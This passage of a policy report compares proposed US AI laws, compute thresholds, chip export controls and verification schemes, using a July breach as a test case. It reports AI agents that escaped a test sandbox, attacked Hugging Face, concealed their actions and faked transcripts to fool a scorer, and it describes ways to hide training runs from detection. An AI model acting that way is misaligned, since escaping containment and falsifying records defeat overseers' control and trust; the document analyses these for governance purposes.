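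In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed an earlier bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require government testing before release. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the Energy Department would run the tests and could demand a model's code, training data and weights. The tests would assess the likelihood of loss of control and "scheming behavior", so they would cover how a model behaves as well as what it can do.

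Sanders and Casar's proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act does not depend on incidents or on tests of a particular model. A summary defines superintelligence partly as a system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". That definition is open to dispute because some current models already outperform people at many intellectual tasks and fail at others. Tom's Hardware reports that Sanders has proposed a 20-year prison term for anyone who develops superintelligence. A criminal law with such a severe penalty would need a definition that engineers could apply before starting a training run.

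| Proposal | What would justify a restriction | Models kept in-house | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | 10 deaths, $100 million in damage, or listed conduct | Not covered | Homeland security secretary |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Imminent catastrophic risk | Development can be suspended | Commerce secretary |
| MONITOR Act | No approval for release | Approval concerns release | New Commerce Department regulator |
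| SAFE AI Act | Failure to meet safety standards, or unacceptable or immediate danger | Tests before internal deployment | Commerce secretary |
| Anthropic's draft | Imminent risk above $1 billion, or above 50 people killed or seriously injured | Covers a model's use as well as release | Federal judge, at Commerce's request |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | No participation in government testing | Tests come before release | Energy Department |
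| Sanders and Casar ban | Superintelligence, whether or not an incident occurs | Development banned | Congress, in advance |

The bills also differ on whether states may set stricter rules. As introduced, FRONTIER would have stopped states from imposing new duties on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's November revision would override only weaker state laws. SAFE AI and MONITOR would also leave stronger state laws in place, while Anthropic's draft would override some of them. A weak federal law that replaced SB 53 could leave governments with less information than California receives now.

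None of this is likely to become law quickly. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on FRONTIER in November and possibly a floor vote on a combined package in December. Lieu wants the Kill Switch Act to pass before the current Congress ends in early January, when unfinished bills lapse. Its chances may improve after that, because Democrats will take control and Lieu will join the House leadership. It may also have Republican support. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, favours a kill switch for models that "go rogue". Any bill would need President Trump's signature unless Congress overrode his veto, and he has called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax".

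### Applying the rules to the Hugging Face breach

The July breach is a useful test of the triggers because it had real victims but came mainly from a model OpenAI had not released. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face reported any deaths or damage near $1 billion.

Lieu and Moran cited the breach when they introduced the Kill Switch Act, but the act appears not to cover it. Broadband Breakfast points out that the act covers only incidents that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and only systems that a company offers to others. The agents' conduct otherwise closely matches what the bill describes, since they pursued an unintended goal and tried to conceal their actions.

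A government lawyer might argue that the structured test covered only what happened inside the sandbox, so the attack on Hugging Face was not part of it. Even if a court agreed, the order could cover only GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model behind a small share of the agents. It might not cover Sol either, because a company must have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year, and Sol was new. The government would have to persuade the court that Sol and its predecessors counted as one system. For the bill to cover a similar breach, Congress would therefore have to remove the exclusion for tests and also include models that a developer uses only internally.

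Anthropic's draft would probably not have allowed an order, though for a different reason. It covers cyberattacks by agents outside their developer's control, but the Commerce Department would also have had to show an imminent risk of catastrophe. The department could have cited the secrets that the agents read on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. But OpenAI had started to contain the agents by the time it told the public on 21 July, so a judge would have had good reason to doubt that a catastrophe was imminent.

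The July version of FRONTIER raises the same difficulty if "catastrophic risk" keeps its meaning from the June draft from which the bill developed. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft defined the term as a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. But FRONTIER's trigger covers the company's actions as well as the model's, and OpenAI had let a test continue after a warning. If OpenAI had insisted on restarting the same test without repairs, the commerce secretary would have had a stronger case.

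MONITOR's approval requirement would not have stopped the main model, because OpenAI says it never intended to release that model. The Risk Evaluation Act has the same gap. Under MONITOR, a regulator could have considered the breach when OpenAI next applied to release something.

SAFE AI comes closest to covering the breach, since it would require tests before internal deployment. But the breach happened during a test, and this requirement would not make the tests safe unless evaluators also had to approve the sandbox. Evaluators working on site might have seen the 27 June alert and asked for a halt, or they might have misjudged it, as OpenAI's staff did.

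SB 53 was already in force in July. Under the law, a critical safety incident includes a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The law excludes behaviour in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". ExploitGym was designed to elicit attacks on software, not faked transcripts, so the exclusion probably does not apply to the faking. OpenAI could still argue that the agents were trying to fool a scorer and not the people monitoring them, or that small, obvious fakes did not increase the risk of catastrophe. If the incident qualified, OpenAI had to report it to the state within 15 days of discovering it, but the state still could not have ordered the company to stop.

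| Rule | Does the breach appear to count? | Likely result in July |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Arguably, because agents faked records | A report to California |
| EU AI Act | The main model was not on the market | None; enforcement began on 2 August |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No | None |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Probably not, unless OpenAI restarted without repairs | None |
| MONITOR Act | Not for an unreleased model | Evidence for a later application |
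| SAFE AI Act | Yes, if the test counts as internal deployment or the danger was immediate | Possible emergency order |
| Anthropic's draft | Right kind of event, but probably too small | None |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Not for an unreleased model | Evidence for later tests |
| Sanders and Casar ban | The breach is irrelevant to it | A pause on advanced AI would already apply |

These answers suggest a trigger for restrictions that none of the proposals clearly contains. If a model reaches an outside system without authorisation, a government could have the power to suspend the affected class of tests until the developer shows that its barriers work. The order could be narrow because it would need only modest evidence. Stopping all training, or withdrawing a model from customers, would require proof of greater danger.

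### What the companies propose

Amodei's essay of 30 November goes much further than Anthropic's draft bill. He had called in June for mandatory tests covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His essay now proposes five principles for legislation:

1. Developers assess the risks of training and using a model internally, as well as of releasing it.
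2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders carry out mandatory tests.
3. Developers accept embedded evaluators.
4. Developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a more capable model to improve future ones.
5. The government can block training or deployment if a model's capabilities pass set limits without matching progress in safeguards.

He would treat federal rules as a minimum that states could exceed, and companies that complied would still be liable for harm they caused. The fifth principle could have applied to the Hugging Face breach without a forecast of 50 casualties, because a breakout is evidence that safeguards have fallen behind. Whether it would have applied depends on limits the essay leaves for legislators to set.

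An Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that the draft bill reflected the framework the company had promoted since June and called its policies "sensible". The company has not explained how the draft's requirement of imminent catastrophe fits the essay's fifth principle. Legislators could put the essay's principles into a bill and ask Anthropic which version it supports.

Andrew Yoon of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI thinks even the essay's plan is too weak. He calls the proposed waiting periods "too fast" and says nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

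OpenAI reversed its position in September, when it called for binding federal safety rules and endorsed four California bills, some of which it had lobbied against. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reports that OpenAI wants a company's duties to depend on what its model can do, not on the company's size. This would avoid the Kill Switch Act's problem with new models that have not yet earned any money.

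The capability thresholds that OpenAI proposed on 30 November would rely largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The formula is

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

where p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. If it always gave the right piece a probability of one in eight, its perplexity would be 8. At one in four, it would be 4, so a lower number means better prediction. OpenAI calls it the "closest approximation of model IQ" and would use it alongside other evaluations.

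A developer can measure perplexity during pre-training, before it lets the model use any tools. A perplexity threshold could therefore work as a development control at a stage when most of the other triggers could not. But companies would have to use the same text and a common unit, because their models divide text into pieces differently. A developer could also change its score by training on similar text.

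Perplexity is also a weak indicator of whether a model respects limits. Post-training can make two models with similar perplexity behave very differently, so a perplexity threshold would not detect a containment failure. The failure would matter when the developer had to demonstrate adequate safeguards to pass the next threshold. OpenAI's statement does not specify any threshold or who would judge the demonstration.

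### Whether a regulator could use the power

CAISI, the office that several of these proposals would rely on or expand, is small. *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that Congress provided up to $10 million for it in the 2026 budget. That is half the Kill Switch Act's highest daily fine. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* notes that CAISI also lacks formal authorisation from Congress. The June draft behind FRONTIER would have authorised the office and $100 million a year for it for three years, though Congress would still have had to appropriate the money separately.

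The effect of a staff shortage depends on the law. Suppose developers finish 20 frontier models in a year and a regulator can properly examine only eight. Under a licensing law, the regulator must delay the other 12 or approve them hastily. If developers can release models unless the regulator objects, the other 12 go out unexamined. Licensing is safer if the regulator refuses to rush, but safe models will wait along with dangerous ones, and companies and their customers will press the regulator to clear the backlog.

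Slowness is another weakness. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use a kill switch law immediately against a cyber intrusion. The July breach supports his view, since it was over before OpenAI knew about it. Thierer also fears that officials will misuse the power and that companies will do only what the law requires. The dispute over June's export controls makes the first fear reasonable. But a regulator too slow to interrupt an attack could still stop the next test from starting. OpenAI, for example, restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, ten days after a serious warning.

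New laws would also take time to work. The Kill Switch Act would require rules within 90 days of passing. SAFE AI's emergency powers would begin almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start after 18 months, which would be July 2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027. By comparison, OpenAI went from models older than GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra in the 18 months before December 2026.

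The hardest problem is that regulators depend on developers for information. California learns only what companies report, and companies can't report incidents they haven't noticed. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill would help by letting officials demand the model itself, and SAFE AI would put officials inside the company. Both approaches require people who can interpret what they find, and AI companies are trying to hire the same people.

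Licensed private evaluators could supply more staff than a small agency. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay these evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who hoped to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient. A regulator could reduce this incentive by collecting a fee from every developer and assigning the evaluators itself.

Bloomberg reported in July that the administration was considering a related idea, a watchdog modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. That private body oversees American stockbrokers under government supervision and is funded by their fees and fines. An AI version could offer higher salaries than a government department, but the industry would have a say in how it worked. A government agency would need the power to overrule it, including when the watchdog decided that a developer could resume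 testing.

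## Limiting who can train a frontier model

A regulator can enforce an order to stop training if it knows who is training and where. OpenAI and Anthropic are easy to find. Enforcement is harder against a developer the regulator doesn't know about or one outside its jurisdiction. Most proposals for stopping such developers rely on controlling computing power, because frontier training takes a huge number of specialised chips that very few companies can make.

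*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a narrow supply chain for AI chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging used in frontier AI chips. Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could watch all of these companies. Data and research ideas are much harder to control because people can copy them easily.

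The largest sites are also hard to hide. In September 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 megawatts with roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so Colossus 2 draws enough power for more than 900,000 of them.

Developers rarely publish how much computation a training run took. Epoch has estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. The largest runs of 2026 are probably bigger.

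### How a compute threshold works

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. A developer can estimate before it starts whether a planned run will cross the threshold. For pre-training, the usual formula is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the pieces of text it trains on, each a word or part of one. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, so the formula counts only those active parameters.

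A model with 200 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens would take

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 operations

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and in practice training might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would finish the run in about 70 days.

A training run of 2.4 × 10^25 operations would exceed the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 but fall below the 10^26 threshold in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The model would therefore trigger extra duties for its developer in the EU but not in either state.

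Unlike a test, a threshold on the size of a training run can take effect before a model exists, and a model cannot avoid it by behaving well while people are watching. But the size of a training run, like perplexity, is a poor guide to whether a model respects limits. A threshold is therefore reasonable for deciding which models must undergo containment tests, but poor for deciding which of them to restrict.

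### How thresholds age

Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation. The table shows what happens to a capability that takes 10^26 operations today:

| Years from now | Efficiency improves threefold a year | Efficiency improves sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

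At the slower rate, it would take a little over two years before a developer could match one of today's frontier models without reaching even the European threshold. At the faster rate, it would take about 15 months.

Estimates of the true rate vary. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024) found that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That is an improvement of about 2.8 times a year, with a 95% interval of 1.8 to 5.3, so a sixfold rate is slightly above the top of the interval. Amodei guessed in January 2025 that the rate was about fourfold.

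In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the gain in algorithmic efficiency since 2012 came from changes that help large training runs far more than small ones. A small hidden project might therefore catch up more slowly than the headline rates of progress suggest.

Governments can lower a compute threshold as training becomes more efficient. The European Commission can change its threshold without new legislation, and California's technology department must recommend any updates to the state's definitions every year from 2027. But a lower threshold covers more developers and smaller sites, which are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten call the level at which a policy stops working its "enforcement breaking point".

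### What the count leaves out

The formula counts pre-training but not reinforcement learning. Suppose the developer of the example model then had it make a billion attempts at practice tasks, with each attempt 10,000 tokens long. Producing those tokens and training on them would take about eight operations per parameter for each token, or 1.6 × 10^25 in all, bringing the total to 4 × 10^25. SB 53 and the Commission's guidelines both count these operations, but an outsider who knew only the model's size and the amount of text would leave them out of an estimate.

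Even an accurate count of the compute used for reinforcement learning would not show how that training changed the model. A run too short to add much to total compute can still reward a model for using forbidden methods, as OpenAI's training did in the mock social network case.

Thresholds also leave out the computation used to run a model. If a company lets a model write 100 times as many tokens before it answers, each answer takes about 100 times as much computation, but the training total stays the same. Running many copies together doesn't change that total either, although the Hugging Face breach depended on hundreds of agents cooperating.

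Further training of an existing model can also escape notice. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third as much computation as the original training. For the example model, that threshold is 8 × 10^24 operations. A company could change the model's behaviour a great deal with far less. The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 operations as a systemic risk, but only if it knows the model exists.

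### Chip export controls

Governments can try to stop developers who would ignore a legal threshold by keeping advanced AI chips away from them. The United States has restricted sales of these chips to China since 2022, but its policy has wavered. According to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026), the Commerce Department stopped presuming in January 2026 that it would refuse licences for chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200 and began judging applications case by case.

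*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips had been approved for Chinese buyers by 11 May. That number equals nearly four-fifths of the 1.12 million chips that Epoch attributes to China without naming their owners. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China.

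Smuggling is another way to get restricted chips. PC Gamer's *The US just allowed China to get Nvidia H200 chips* describes a $160 million case in which the defendants allegedly relabelled chips with a fake company's name and declared them as generic computer parts. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports that the Justice and Commerce Departments said in November 2026 that prosecutors had charged 17 people in six such investigations.

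Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips and rents out their computing power, is the most prominent suspect. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024. Nvidia put it on a "no sell" list in June 2025, the same month that American and Singaporean officials inspected its premises. But Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a *New York Times* report that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for another eight months. An earlier investigation claimed that Megaspeed helped move about $2 billion worth of chips into China.

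Nobody has proved these allegations. Megaspeed says it complies with the law, and Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission for its shipments. UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China* reports that in December 2025 Nvidia's own review found no evidence of diversion. The departments' joint statement announced no charges against Megaspeed.

Even if Megaspeed is innocent, the government was slow. On 23 November 2026, at least 22 months after the investigation began, the Commerce Department added the company to its Entity List, which means suppliers need a licence to sell to it. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, $2 billion would buy about 67,000 chips. If they were as fast as H100s, they could perform 10^26 operations in about six weeks. A two-year investigation is therefore too slow to prevent a training run, even if it leads to a smuggler being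 punished.

Congress may soon tighten the controls. Three bills were on course to become part of the annual defence bill when Eastland wrote *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* in early December, though neither chamber had yet passed the final version:

- The **AI Overwatch Act** would ban sales to China of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell series, which is a generation ahead of the H200. Eastland reports that the ban would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe the updated version as permanent. It would also limit Chinese companies' remote use of such chips.
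- The **Chip Security Act** would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking exported chips or monitoring inventories.
- The **Match Act** would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. American officials would first negotiate with allies and then impose the controls on foreign companies.

Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), written by a former congressman, argues against the bills. In 1998 he voted to treat commercial satellites as munitions, and foreign manufacturers responded by designing satellites without American parts. He fears the same will happen with chips, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

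Huawei's growth limits what American controls can achieve. The United States can trace an Nvidia chip through Nvidia's records, but it would need China's cooperation to trace a Huawei chip. The controls did not necessarily cause Huawei's growth, because China wanted its own chip industry anyway.

### Customer checks by cloud providers

A developer can train on chips it does not own. When the United States stopped Chinese companies from buying the best chips, data centres in South-East Asia bought them and rented out their computing power. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the rules appeared to allow this. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, had advised that selling computing capacity was not an export.

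On 16 November 2026 BIS issued a rule to close the gap. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that will give a company based in China or certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of processing performance. The unit combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s. On the earlier assumptions, that many chips would take more than a year to perform 10^25 operations and more than ten years to perform 10^26.

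The rule depends on customer checks. Exporters are expected to keep records of how a data centre checks its customers and their ultimate owners, and to treat a refusal to provide this information as a warning sign. A data centre that later changes how it uses the chips may need a new licence. Centres already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to obtain one.

A customer could avoid the limit by hiding its owner behind other companies, or by renting from several data centres that do not know about one another. The limit covers linked data centres that share a workload, but each provider may see only its own part. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) rate strict customer checks as moderately effective. They find that such checks work well before a sale but cannot monitor what happens afterwards.

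The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it had none. BIS now says that its 2023 rules already prohibited the practice.

Cloud providers could also help enforce a domestic restriction. If a court or agency ordered an American developer to stop a certain type of training, the developer's cloud providers could cut off the chips it rented for it. They would need to know which jobs the order covered, or they might also cut off customers' access to the developer's existing models.

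### Checking where chips are

An inspector can visit a data centre and check the serial numbers on its chips against export records. Avellar and Grunewald rate such visits as highly effective but too expensive for routine use. Smugglers can also deceive inspectors. In a 2026 indictment, prosecutors allege that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro filled a site with non-working replica servers, labelled to look real, after the actual servers had gone to China. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

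Measuring response times is a cheaper way to check where a chip is. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, which signs a reply with its built-in key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from a chip no more than 1,000 kilometres from the server. An owner can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but cannot make a distant chip seem nearer unless the key has been copied or stolen. Several servers in different places can narrow down the location.

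This method works only when the chip is running and connected, so it gives little information while chips are in transit or storage. It also doesn't show who is using the chip. Avellar and Grunewald recommend it as a first check, followed by a video or site inspection if something looks wrong. They consider it feasible within about a year, though nobody yet uses it to enforce export controls.

The chip industry has called compulsory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia weakened that objection on 30 November by announcing that it would require some overseas cloud companies to install software that can report the location of Nvidia's processors. Auditors would still need to check whether a dishonest owner could make the software report a false location.

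Staffing would be a problem even with good technology. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think this would not fully solve the agency's shortage of resources. They suggest using accredited private auditors, much as some bills in Congress would use private evaluators to examine models.

### Detection by power use

Governments also have to find undeclared sites. Satellites can see a large data centre's distinctive cooling equipment, and electricity records can help identify its heavy power use. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

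Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect facilities above about 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. Ten megawatts is enough to power the 10,000 chips in the earlier example, which could in 70 days train a model well above the European threshold of 10^25 operations. Anyone enforcing a limit at that threshold would therefore have to look for sites at or below the smallest size that satellites reliably detect.

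Public records give only a partial picture of who owns frontier AI chips and where they are. Epoch has identified facilities holding about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it looked only for large sites. It could trace 15.7 million chips to the companies that owned them, but knowing the owner does not always reveal where the chips are. Hundreds of thousands of chips, and possibly millions, have no known owner.

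Heavy power use can help locate a large data centre, but it does not show whether the site is training a new model or serving chatbot customers, since the two may look much alike. To find out, someone has to go inside or monitor the chips.

### Training spread across many sites

A training run is harder to detect if the developer can divide it among many small sites. Chips normally sit close together because they exchange huge amounts of data. Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo in 2023 that lets groups of chips work separately for many steps and then exchange a summary of what they have learned. Google DeepMind reported in January 2025 that a newer version needed about a hundredth of the bandwidth of the earlier one.

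Others have trained models over the internet. In late 2024 Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens using chips on three continents. The formula gives 6 × 10^22 operations. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that volunteers trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. That comes to roughly 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about a twentieth of the European threshold and a thousandth of Epoch's estimate for Grok 4.

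In December 2025 Epoch estimated that the largest training runs conducted over the internet had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with about fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, internet training would take about five years to close a thousandfold gap. They may well not, because each increase requires many more participants with expensive chips.

A single well-funded organisation is a more serious concern than a network of volunteers. It could spread 50,000 H100s across ten 5-megawatt sites, each too small for satellites to detect reliably. Together, the sites could perform 10^26 operations in about 58 days if the distance between them didn't slow them down, or in about four months if it halved their speed. Those 50,000 chips are only 0.25% of the world's frontier AI chips.

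The organisation would still have to buy the chips secretly, connect the sites and keep hundreds of people quiet. Nobody has publicly demonstrated a run of this size on such small sites. Tracking new chips from the factory would make a secret run much harder, so chip records are probably a better defence than satellites, although the records cannot help with chips that went missing before tracking began.

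Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across data centres than pre-training, because each site can generate the model's attempts at tasks and send back only the results. In May 2025 Prime Intellect used this approach to train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters. A government that orders a developer to stop reinforcement learning on a misbehaving model therefore cannot rely on finding one large, busy data centre, and needs access to the developer's records and staff.

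### What an agreement with China would have to verify

American controls can slow Chinese developers but cannot make them follow a rule, such as one requiring a model to pass containment tests before further training. That would take an agreement, and each country would want evidence that the other was complying. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem into four tasks:

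1. Confirm that each declared model came from the training its developer described.
2. Confirm that test results are genuine and that the models, data and code have the required properties.
3. Account for all the computing work done in known data centres.
4. Confirm that nobody has hidden data centres or large, scattered collections of chips.

The first two would catch a developer that submitted a well-behaved model for testing but used a different one in-house, and the other two would catch undeclared training.

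Baker and colleagues describe six possible layers of verification. Three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and each country's intelligence agencies. Governments could start using these fairly soon, though nobody knows how well they would work against a state determined to cheat. The other three rely on technology: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data travelling between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use.

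The technical methods would check a developer's declaration of what its chips had done. A trusted device would record the data passing between the chips, and inspectors could then rerun part of the declared work on a small secure computer to see whether the results matched. Power readings would help show whether the chips had also done undeclared work.

The equipment is not ready. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers a schematic design for a recording device that both sides could trust. Baker and colleagues expect a cheater could get around the chip features and outside devices until researchers solve several remaining problems. Inspectors must also avoid exposing a company's weights and code, since neither country would accept an inspection system that helped the other steal them.

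Even a trustworthy recorder might misclassify the work it records. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that a user or a model could disguise forbidden work as permitted work. Reinforcement learning makes the disguise easier because much of it consists of running a model to produce answers, as a chatbot service does.

A complete pause would be simpler to verify than a narrow restriction. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if monitoring leaves doubts, inspectors can have the chips switched off and check that they stay off. If an order allows customer service and safety research but forbids one kind of training, inspectors have to understand what each chip is doing. The narrow restrictions that make most sense after a single test failure are therefore the hardest for two rival countries to check.

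*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a similar compromise. Ideally, an international body might approve a developer's safety case before dangerous work went ahead. Because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to specify this, the paper considers limits on pre-training computation instead. Inspectors could check such a limit more easily, but they could not use it to determine whether a model stayed inside its sandbox.

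A country might also refuse an inspection. Baker and colleagues suggest treating refusal as a sign of a violation, as inspectors do in nuclear non-proliferation. The other country would still have to decide how to respond, and restarting its own training might be the only response it was sure it could carry out.

### The incident channel between the United States and China

Presidents Trump and Xi reached a much more modest agreement in September 2026. According to the White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to establish a channel for communicating about incidents. These terms do not limit training or provide for inspections.

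The channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If AI agents from an American company broke into Chinese infrastructure, China might mistake it for a deliberate attack by the United States. In the Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says it is unclear how either government would reassure the other in such a case. An investor quoted in the same article asks how the text defines an "incident" and who will answer at each end.

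Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. Trump opposed global AI regulation there, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

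A government also cannot share information it does not have. If the July breach had hit a Chinese company, American officials would have had nothing to tell Beijing during the attack, even with a working hotline, because OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible.

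## Limiting who can use or copy a finished model

Controls on chips don't restrict a model that is already trained. Whether anyone can restrict it depends mainly on who holds its weights, because a developer can check who uses a model it hosts and cut off their access, but cannot recall published weights.

Controls on a hosted model can take effect quickly but cut off more users than they target. The June export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 applied to use by any foreign person. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all its customers (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). If it had known more about its users, it could have cut off only some of them.

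### How trusted access works

Under trusted access, applicants must prove who they are and explain what they want a sensitive model for before the developer lets them use it. The developer gives each user a version suited to that purpose, records what they do with it, and withdraws access if they break the rules.

OpenAI's Daybreak programme, which offers models for defensive cybersecurity, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue provides GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards adjusted for authorised security work, according to Morris in *Daybreak Blue and Red Give Defenders New Access to Frontier AI*. Daybreak Red provides specialised models for riskier research, including GPT-5.6-Cyber, which handles requests that general-purpose models often refuse. The blogger jakubfras writes in *Part 1 OpenAI Daybreak Explained* that users who pass an identity check still need separate approval for the specialised model.

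Individuals and security teams can apply for access themselves, or a security company can use the models on its customers' behalf. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists 16 such partners, including IBM, Cisco and CrowdStrike. The partners keep control of the model and do not pass access on to their customers. Depending on the work, OpenAI may require identity checks, an agreed list of systems to test, logging, monitoring and human oversight.

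OpenAI did not say in that announcement how many people use Daybreak. In April it had begun expanding an earlier scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to TestingCatalog. Mboizi (2026) reports in *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* that in September the company promised $1 billion in subsidised access and support, which it wants defenders to use within six months. A programme that grows this quickly has to check many applicants in a short time.

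Anthropic admitted far fewer users to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release because of its skill at finding security flaws. The first partners in April 2026 included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and Fortune (2026) reported that roughly 40 other organisations responsible for critical software also received access. On 2 June, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) announced about 150 more, in over 15 countries and in industries such as power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first.

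That makes about 200 organisations. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will eventually need such tools. Even if the number is only 200,000, the programme had reached about one in a thousand of them.

Trusted access mainly protects against misuse. It gives the developer some confidence in the user, but a well-meaning user's agent can still go beyond its assignment. After a containment failure, the list of permitted systems and the monitoring therefore matter more than the identity check. The developer should be able to stop an agent as well as close an account.

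### Shared and stolen accounts

A small group reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview through a contractor's computing environment on the day Anthropic announced the model. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group had not used the model for cyberattacks, but it still had access about two weeks later.

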